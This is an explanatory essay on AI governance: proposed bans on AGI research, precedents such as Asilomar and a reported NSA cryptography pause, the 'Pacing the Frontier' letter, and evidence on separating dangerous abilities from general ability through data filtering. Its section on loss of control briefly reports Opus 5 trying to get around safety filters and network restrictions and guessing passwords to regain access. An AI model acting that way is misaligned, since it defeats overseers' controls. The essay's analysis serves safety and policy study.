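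Computing power is an indirect measure of what Aguirre wants to prohibit. A very large weather-forecasting model might exceed a cap without being autonomous or general, while a well-designed agent might stay below it and have all three properties. Fixed caps would also become less effective at the rate that worries Scher and colleagues, so governments would have to keep lowering them or restrict research as well.

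Under Aguirre's liability rule, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability and pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for an exemption. The rule might deter investors and insurers, but it would be of little use after the kind of disaster Aguirre has in mind, because humans would no longer run the courts.

His reasons are broader than those of Scher and colleagues. They include the concentration of power in a few companies, the loss of most office jobs, new weapons, and war between states racing for an advantage. He thinks many of these dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. But his most basic reason is that a superhuman general system would be "inherently uncontrollable". He accepts that people could misuse Tool AI, but thinks societies can govern that risk, as they do with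 other powerful technologies.

### Precedents in biology and cryptography

Scientists have stopped their own research before. In 1975, after a voluntary pause on some experiments, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on voluntary guidelines that, as Scher and colleagues recount, ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes.

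Asilomar shows that researchers will sometimes accept a prohibition without a law. It is a weaker precedent for AGI than it looks, because the prohibited experiments were a small part of what biologists wanted to do, whereas a ban on building AGI would forbid the main purpose of the leading AI companies.

The 2026 American policy on biology denies federal funding for dangerous experiments. A scientist may be unsure how an experiment will turn out, but at least knows which organism it uses and who is funding it.

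The most recent precedent concerns AI directly. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) states that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Unpublished findings by the two companies had caused alarm, but people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that they did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects websites, email and online banking.

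OpenAI had already limited its own work. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

Accounts of the government's request conflict. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause, but could not establish whether all of them had done so. According to the article, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

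Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods unpublished and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement mentioned no pause, but the safeguards cover internal models as well as commercial ones, so they may also limit the companies' own research.

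Each of these restrictions picks out something fairly specific, as does the legal one that most resembles Article VIII. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes data about manufacturing atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private person produces it, unless officials decide to exempt it. (Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.)

| Restriction | What it stops | What can continue |
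|---|---|---|
| Asilomar guidelines, 1975 | Certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms | Other recombinant DNA research |
| US biology policy, 2026 | Federal funding for making biological agents more dangerous | Other life sciences research, including most purely computational work |
| Reported cryptography request, 2026 | Most research on cryptography at two AI companies | A small team working with the NSA, and all other AI research |
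| Article VIII, proposed in 2025 | Research that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | AI research for specific applications |

A biologist knows before starting whether an experiment involves a dangerous organism, and a mathematician knows whether a problem is about breaking a cipher. Whether Article VIII applies to research depends more on the outcome. Nobody could be sure in advance how much the transformer would improve AI, and a committee asked to approve it might have seen it as just a better way to translate sentences.

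The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, objects to restricting even the specific kind of research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes being careful about disclosing a discovery, which she supports, from slowing discovery itself. She argues that mathematical results will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from finding the same things. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

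Her argument fits cryptography well. A weakness in a cipher exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and defenders who know about it can switch to another cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. An AGI is different because it does not exist until somebody builds it, so researchers have nothing to expose and repair.

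Her point about containment applies to both, but it assumes that adversaries would make the discovery on their own. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the American work. If adversaries would learn a result mainly through theft, slowing the research does slow them down.

### Objections to a ban

AGI research is hard to distinguish from ordinary machine learning. Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train its scan-reading model with a tenth of the computing power. The team was working on medical diagnosis, which Article VIII leaves unrestricted. But if the method works equally well on general models, it is the kind of research the article is meant to stop.

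Scher and colleagues anticipate cases like this and propose that each country set up a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The hospital team would have to recognise what it had found, report it and give up publishing it, which is a lot to ask of people who thought they were doing radiology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", but they hope it would do little damage in other fields.

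Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about catching deliberate violations, because they estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures would probably detect a large company project, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people pursuing an unusual approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The ban is therefore most reliable if AGI continues to need large projects.

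The monitoring would also give governments new powers over scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence under its developers' control might put one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. The comparison is fair if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence soon, but it is less reassuring to researchers whose governments already monitor scientists for other reasons.

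A ban could also prevent some safety research. Researchers experiment on capable models to study how they deceive or disobey. Many improvements also make models both safer and more useful, such as methods that make them follow instructions more reliably, and a strict reviewer could prohibit these. The treaty would let researchers keep working with existing models, but they could not study problems that appear only in more capable ones.

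Some AI developers hope that early AGIs will do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". A less capable AGI might fail to solve the problem, while a more capable one would be more dangerous to consult. Someone would also first have to ensure that the early AGIs were trustworthy, or find a way to get honest work out of them if they weren't.

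There is still a case for waiting. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi quotes a commenter who says that pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents have since sped up the best safety researchers so much that six extra months might now be decisive. If so, a pause becomes more valuable as models improve. But waiting for the most productive time to pause makes sense only if one can recognise it, and postponing also becomes riskier as models improve, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

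For a single country, the hardest objection to answer is that rivals would continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Even if one of the bills before Congress became law and slowed American companies, it would therefore gain little time by itself. Scher and colleagues propose a global agreement for this reason, though they accept that the political will for one does not exist.

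### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

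As thezvi stresses, they asked for a way to slow down to be prepared in case it became necessary, not for anyone to slow down yet. That is much less than Scher and colleagues or Aguirre want, and someone could sign the request while hoping that companies would build AGI as soon as possible.

The statement nonetheless gives the same reason. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signers see a real risk that capabilities will then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It does not mention criminals, terrorists or hostile armies. About a week before the statement, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which may have made loss of control seem less hypothetical.

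The signers' views differ considerably. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Gao's colleague Dean Ball does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but considers it negligent not to have a plan. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worries about both misuse and AI that does not do what its developers intend. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that many people in the industry want the option of slowing down, but offer little support for any particular restriction.

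Most of their colleagues did not sign. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind's. These figures are weak evidence of what the rest think, since many do not work on research and some may not have seen the statement in its first day.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement for understating the danger. It refers to buying time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Soares thinks neither would contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. In that case, the tools for pacing would help only if people used them to stop. Thezvi replies that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Both are probably right, and the vagueness that let so many people sign will make it harder for them to agree on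 when to use the tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Both had reasons to want a common rule. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it, "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". If one company stops while the others continue, it loses customers and staff, and someone else builds the same system slightly later. Fortune (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI wants an international organisation that could slow development when needed.

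If companies really are stuck in this situation, a conditional promise is the most that a sensible company would make, even though it requires nothing of the company until the others agree. A better test of companies' sincerity is whether they help to create the conditions, for example by letting outsiders verify what they are training.

A pause could also begin when tests reveal a dangerous ability, instead of applying to a whole field. *Coordinated Pausing*, written at about the time of GPT-4, proposes such a scheme for AI developers. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that AGI laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This rule is easier to state than Article VIII and stops less harmless work, but it relies on tests that find the ability before it does damage. It could also guard against misuse, since the dangerous ability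 might be helping someone make a weapon.

### What misuse alone would justify

Narrow AI can also help people do terrible things, and a ban on AGI research would not cover much of it. Article VIII explicitly permits research on drug discovery, so it would presumably have allowed the original version of the model that researchers altered to propose toxic molecules. Aguirre's category of Tool AI would also include the original model.

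Scher and colleagues reply, coherently, that humanity could probably survive the catastrophes people might cause with AI, but not a permanent loss of control to AI itself. They add that a halt would also reduce misuse, so people who are not worried about loss of control might still support it. However, this makes reducing misuse a side benefit of their proposal. A restriction designed to prevent misuse would be unlikely to exempt drug discovery and forbid more efficient chips, as theirs does.

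The earlier example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how dangerous misuse would have to be to justify not building a model. In that example, a monitored service brought users $18 billion of benefit a year, and public weights created a 2% annual chance of an attack that did $100 billion of damage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that thieves steal the weights as soon as the service opens. The expected damage is then 50% of 2% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. Not building the model would avoid that damage but give up the $18 billion annual benefit.

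The damage after a theft would have to average $36 billion a year for the two to be equal. A 36% annual chance of the same attack would be enough, as would a 2% annual chance of one that did $1.8 trillion of damage. A severe pandemic could easily do that much, so misuse alone might justify stopping work on a model that greatly helped people to start one. But this holds only if stopping kept anyone from building the model. If a rival would build it anyway, the cautious country would lose the benefit and might delay the model by only six months.

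Even then, the restriction need not cover AGI research in general. If nearly all the danger came from help with pathogens, restricting the training data or experiments that gave the model that ability would be far less burdensome, provided this didn't ruin its other abilities. If it did, developers might have to pause work on that model until they could secure it.

The risk of misuse also justifies restricting research that directly produces a means of attack, such as a method for breaking a widely used cipher or making a virus more contagious, whether a person or an AI does the work. Developers could reasonably keep such results secret while defenders made repairs, and governments could limit who worked on them, as the NSA reportedly wanted to do. These restrictions would have a clear end point. Once everyone who relied on a weak cipher had replaced it, there would be little reason to stop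 anyone from studying how to break it. A ban based on the risk of losing control of AI has no comparable end point, because it would have to last until researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that will take.

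## Whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general ability

If a developer could train an AGI that was excellent at medicine, law and engineering but no help in making a biological weapon, publishing its weights would add little to the risk of a biological attack. People on both sides of the argument over open release would then have much less to disagree about. But if the ability to help with weapons comes with general ability, nobody can restrict one without restricting the other. Whether the two can be separated also matters for research, because limiting certain training data is only worthwhile if the dangerous ability depends on that data.

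Separating a dangerous ability from general ability would mean building a model that lacks the dangerous ability. A model that merely declines to use it is less safe, because people can often bypass or remove its safeguards. Ability and inclination can also vary separately. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. More capable models were hardly better behaved, but the correlation doesn't measure how much harm they could do.

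### Correlations across models

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined standard benchmarks into a general capabilities score, then measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of models matched the ranking by that score. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and zero would mean no relation. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the correlation was 94.7% among base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, and 89.7% among chat models. For a set of mathematics problems, the figures were 84.4% and 61.5%.

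MedQA tests specialised knowledge, though not hazardous knowledge, and knowledge of dangerous pathogens probably follows the same pattern. Results from July 2026 suggest the same for much newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as substantially stronger than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in all areas. Opus 5 also did significantly better on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, reaching about the level of Mythos 5, though Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in that field. The training data are proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much of this gain came from general progress and how much from learning more biology.

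A correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge across models is good evidence that models will probably learn more dangerous things as they become more capable, if developers do nothing to prevent it. It is poor evidence about what would happen if developers tried. Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a general test, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test of hazardous knowledge. The correlation is perfect, but perhaps all five developers trained on whatever they could find on the internet, and the larger models learned more of everything. A sixth developer who left out the hazardous documents might get 80 on the first test and 30 on the second. The first five models are no evidence against this, because nobody trained them that way.

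A weak correlation between general and dangerous abilities would not show that they can be separated either, since it could result from noisy tests or from models that are too similar. A more informative test would be whether a dangerous ability still improves when a developer tries not to train it.

### The origin of Mythos's cyber skill

Anthropic has come fairly close to running that experiment with hacking. Its account begins with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

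Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the earlier Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

The UK's AI Security Institute also considers such skills a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in its tests. Epoch AI cautions that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimates that GPT-5.5 is only two or three months ahead of the earlier trend, while the version that Anthropic's partners received is seven months ahead. Still, if two companies reach similar abilities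 at about the same time, the cause is less likely to be something peculiar to one company's training.

A model that nobody explicitly trained to hack may still have learned from many security manuals, bug reports and discussions of past attacks. Anthropic's statement shows that targeted training is unnecessary, but not that the skill would have appeared if the company had also removed all security material from the general training data.

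Opus 5 provides better evidence, because Anthropic deliberately avoided training it on cyber tasks, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains. Its cyber skills improved substantially anyway. The company's results, all with safeguards switched off, include these:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software targets in which the model found a way to cause at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
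| Targets in the same test where it took full control of the program's execution | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a full exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated multi-stage cyber operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5, which had no targeted cyber training, was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but considerably worse at exploiting them. It still produced about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, a smaller model also without such training, completed only 3.3% of the multi-stage operations. General ability therefore seems to bring substantial hacking ability.

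The remaining gap in exploitation between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 might be a sign of partial separation, because Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the peak score of Fable 5, the public model of the Mythos class, in one test of ordinary programming. However, Mythos 5 could be better at exploits because of its size or some other difference in training. Avoiding targeted training of Opus 5 does not fully explain the gap, since Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these skills either, and Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than that model.

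Even partial separation would be useful. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would be much more useful to defenders than to attackers. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber abilities while training Opus 4.7, and thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the resulting model as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cyber ability.

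That may have held the skill back for one generation, but Opus 5's rapid improvement suggests that it is hard to keep doing so. The AI Security Institute also found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ less in practice than the exploit tests suggest. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 5 reached the final goal in eight of ten attempts at the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The institute judged it about as capable as the Mythos models of attacking small companies with weak security once it had access to their networks.

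### Filtering the training data

The best evidence that developers can separate dangerous abilities from general ability comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch in the same way, except that they removed most of the text about dangerous biology from the training data for some of them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

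Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document containing at least two of the terms counted as suspect. The strict filter removed every suspect document, which amounted to 8.42% of all documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A looser version passed the suspect documents from the final phase to a small classifier trained to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary science, and removed only 4.96% of the documents in that phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

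O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran another version in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others. In that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense were no worse than those of the unfiltered model.

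The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, training them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps. The effects of filtering also survived further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid the safeguards added to other models for comparison.

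This is a large improvement over earlier methods, but the attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took roughly 17 hours on two advanced chips. A government or a wealthy criminal group could afford much more. The models were also weak, since the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public version of the hazardous test. Removing dangerous knowledge may be easier in a model that has little of it than in a leading model.

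Filtering probably also harms legitimate users more than the general scores indicate. When O'Brien and colleagues tested for damage to legitimate biology, they used high-school and college questions and excluded virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlapped too much with the removed material. That is a sensible way to test for damage to unrelated subjects, but a vaccine researcher needs virology, and such users would turn to the model mainly for the knowledge that was removed.

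Developers already use this kind of filter. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI reused filters from its closed model GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies have not explained precisely what they removed or how they tested the effect, so it is hard to learn much from their experience.

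### Suppression and removable modules

Later work has tried to make removal more durable and less wasteful. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. The trade-off between this protection and performance on other text improved as models got larger. However, the study's 20-fold result is based on how well models predict medical papers, not on whether they could carry out a dangerous project.

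Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They admit that it is hard to build a good classifier for dual-use information, but consider filtering safer than relying on today's safeguards. They suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer could teach the filtered model the missing material instead of training the complete one from scratch, which would be fairly cheap for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

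A method called GRAM could avoid even that extra training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes how AE Studio, working with the company, added a separate group of artificial neurons to a model for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in place for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, each either on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

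In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the gap between "on" and "off" grew with model size. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any Claude model. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Specialised biology models raise a similar doubt. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it further. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much protection the filter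 gave before that further training. It is also unclear whether the good results from language models apply to biology models.

### Thinking Machines' programme

The AI company Thinking Machines argues for open weights partly on the grounds that dangerous abilities can be separated from general ability. In July 2026 it published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that uses 41 billion at a time, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026). Later that month the company set out its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which questions the common assumption that dangerous abilities appear automatically as models become more intelligent.

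The company hypothesizes that some dangerous abilities do not appear unless a model trains on the relevant material. In biology, it argues, much of the important knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and reagents work. A model learns these from particular documents and would have trouble inferring them by general reasoning. A developer could therefore leave those documents out of the training data without affecting most users. The company acknowledges that a sufficiently good reasoner might work out the missing knowledge, and that dangerous and ordinary science may overlap too much to separate cleanly.

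Thinking Machines has not reported its own experiment testing this hypothesis. Its evidence for separation comes largely from O'Brien and colleagues, whose models had less than 1% as many parameters as Inkling. Its own results concern whether Inkling was safe to release. The company ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and measured what Inkling could do when it no longer refused harmful requests. It concluded that releasing Inkling would probably not add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

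This is a reasonable test of marginal risk, but a model can pass it without any separation of abilities, by being no better than its rivals. The test also becomes easier to pass whenever someone publishes a more dangerous model. OpenAI used a similar comparison to justify its 2025 open-weight release, and Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel made this criticism of it in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of that release, without comparable evaluations.

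Thinking Machines proposes releasing more capable models in stages. Defenders would get early access through a monitored service to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could also adapt the model for their own work while the company kept the weights, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get a monitored service before the company published anything. At each stage the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and it might never release the weights. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify each step, so the plan is hard to evaluate.

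In August, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on such questions. One proposed experiment would train a model in defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, and measure how much its offensive skills improved as a side effect. Another project would build better classifiers for hazardous data. To its credit, the company is asking for research on the assumptions behind its own plan, but this also means that release decisions cannot yet rely on separation.

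### Specific facts and shared skills

How far dangerous abilities can be separated from general ability seems to differ between biology and cybersecurity. A model could be very good at reasoning and still be unable to say which laboratory conditions keep a particular virus alive, because people find that out by experiment. Most users will never need this information. If a developer removes the papers that report it from the training data, the model loses a few facts but can still reason about biology.

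Finding a software flaw depends much less on rare facts. A programmer repairing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it both have to understand what the code does, imagine unusual inputs and notice where the author made a mistake. Companies train models in these skills because they make the models good at programming. A developer could remove every article about hacking from the training data, but a model that understood programs well might still find flaws by reading the code. Removing enough of that understanding to prevent this would ruin the model for ordinary programming.

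GRAM isn't clearly a counterexample, even though cybersecurity was one of the four subjects its developers removed. They measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could find a flaw in an unfamiliar program. Someone who can't finish the sentences in a security textbook may still be good at spotting mistakes in code.

Biology and cybersecurity differ in degree. Biology also requires planning, judgement and practical troubleshooting, which general models keep after filtering, and some cyberattacks depend on obscure technical details that a filter could remove. The results for Opus 5 suggest that the ability to write exploits may be easier to separate from general ability than the ability to find flaws. For now, Anthropic mostly restricts uses rather than removing abilities. Opus 5's safeguards let anyone search for flaws in source code, which programmers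 normally have for their own software. They block searches of finished programs without the source code, which attackers do more often. Anthropic can enforce this distinction only while it hosts the model.

Loss of control is probably the hardest danger to address by removing abilities. To escape oversight, an AI system would need to plan, persist after failures and understand computer systems, and customers want AI agents with these same abilities. During internal use, Anthropic occasionally caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, apparently to finish a user's task. One early version lost access to a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. A developer could hardly remove this persistence without making the model less useful, so the developer would have to change how the model is inclined to use it.

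### Learning what was removed

An AGI can by definition do most cognitive tasks, including learning a subject from documents. If virology were left out of its training, it might therefore fill the gap by reading, as a capable doctor who skipped the virology course could.

O'Brien and colleagues found that even their small filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology that were hard for a non-expert but easy for one who had the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous material, reduced this ability, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood every attack, even in combination.

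They reply that if the documents are easy to find, a person could simply read them, so the model adds little. This is fairly convincing for single facts, but much less so for a whole project, where someone has to find hundreds of papers, decide which are reliable and fit their methods together. An untrained person could not do that quickly, but an AGI with a search engine might, since relearning what its developer had removed would be part of the skilled work that makes AGI useful to an attacker.

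A model might not need an explanation of a whole dangerous project to carry it out. Thinking Machines is asking researchers to study whether a model that learns planning, tool use and specialised knowledge separately can combine them into a dangerous behaviour that nobody demonstrated to it. If it can, a filter that recognised only obviously dangerous documents would miss many of the documents that teach the separate skills.

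However, a model cannot confidently deduce a missing experimental result, and it cannot look the result up if nobody has published it. It would have to run the experiment, which requires a laboratory and perhaps the cooperation of people who would notice. Filtering training data is therefore most useful for knowledge that is also hard to obtain outside the model. Removing a method from the data achieves much less if an open-access journal describes it.

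Filtering that leaves only a partial gap in a model's knowledge can still matter when many steps have to succeed, as in the earlier example of a 20-step project. It might make enough steps unreliable to stop a novice using a mediocre model. A more capable system would restore some of that reliability by finding the right papers, so the protection would probably shrink as general ability improved.

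How well filtering protects also depends on who controls the model's documents and tools. A company that hosts a filtered model can decide what the model reads, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge. But anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to any documents they like. Filtering was meant to make open release safer, and it probably does, but it protects best when the developer hosts the model itself.

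## What is known about misuse of widely available models

Nobody has released an AGI, so the evidence about misuse comes from weaker models that anyone can already use. Criminals and spies use these models, but counting their attacks doesn't show how much harm the models caused, because many of the attackers would have attacked anyway with older tools.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

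Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the job of estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models into six steps. One threat they work through is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker has software search other software for exploitable flaws:

1. Identify the threat. The attackers might be individuals, small groups or states.
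2. Describe the existing risk. Free tools for finding flaws were already common, and an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies put several layers of protection around their systems, search their own software with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully automated the search with them.
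5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. They could use models to extend their own searches and to spot attacks in progress.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not lose much ground as models improved.

They concluded that open-weight models added little to this risk, but that open-weight image models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce fake sexual images of real people. Many of these image models can run on a phone, so there was little hope of keeping them from anyone.

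The result depends heavily on the baseline. An analyst can compare open release with a world that has only search engines, with a hosted model whose safeguards people sometimes get around, or with the open-weight models already in circulation. The last comparison, which Thinking Machines used for Inkling, can make a long series of releases look harmless because each one adds little risk. Suppose each of ten new models makes attacks 5% more likely to succeed than the model before it. After the tenth, attacks succeed about 63% more often than before the first.

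In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore that someone else may soon publish the same thing, and choose as if they were deciding for the whole field. This is sensible advice for a government, which can set a rule for the whole field, but it is harder for a single company to follow if its rivals will publish regardless.

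Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk is only one side of a release decision. The earlier worked example weighed the added risk against the benefits, but their framework doesn't, and it can't include risks nobody has thought of.

### When publishing helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing potentially dangerous research helps attackers more than defenders. A publication helps attackers if they can apply the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. A major intelligence agency might have made the discovery itself, and a petty criminal might not understand the paper, so attackers of moderate ability gain the most.

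A released model can help people further down the scale than a paper can, because it does some of the applying for them.

Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, a good remedy exists, and the remedy is easy to apply widely. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers then install it automatically. Viruses often don't meet them. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine. Some locks don't meet them either. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and until landlords did that, the publication mainly helped burglars.

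Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security, where conditions are unusually favourable to defenders. They suspect that openness does less for security in AI.

Releasing a model that can find software flaws is different from disclosing a flaw. A researcher who discloses a flaw has usually warned the software's maker first, so a patch may be ready, whereas releasing a capable model lets anyone find flaws that nobody has patched yet. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how quickly they can write patches and get people to install them.

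### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large randomised trial. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

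The participants attempted five tasks: measuring liquids with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

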